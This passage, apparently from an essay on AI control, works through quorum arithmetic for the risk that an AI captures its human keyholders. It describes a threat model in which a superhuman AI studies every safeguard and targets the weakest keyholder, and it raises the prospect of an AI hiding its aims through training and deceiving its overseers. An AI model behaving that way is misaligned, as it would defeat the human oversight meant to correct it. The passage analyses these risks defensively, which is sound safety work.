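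The arithmetic of a quorum also supports this view. A measure that lowers the chance of capturing each keyholder from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces the risk of capture for a 5-of-9 quorum from 0.73 to 0.10. Lowering the chance from 0.9 to 0.7 reduces that risk only from 0.999 to 0.90. For persuasion, the evidence fits this view best, since the AI advisers that worked were tested against current models.

The most pessimistic view is that these measures work only if the AI is already disinclined to attack its keyholders. A superhuman AI with years to plan could study every safeguard, try all five channels and choose the weakest target. Safety would then depend mainly on the AI's training, and a pause or lottery would stop only an AI that was mildly inclined to attack.

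The measures could still be worth having. If training leaves a 5% chance that the guardian attempts capture, and the measures leave a 20% chance that an attempt succeeds, the overall risk is 1%. But this calculation may be too optimistic, because an AI that hid its aims well enough to pass its training would probably also be good at deceiving its keyholders.
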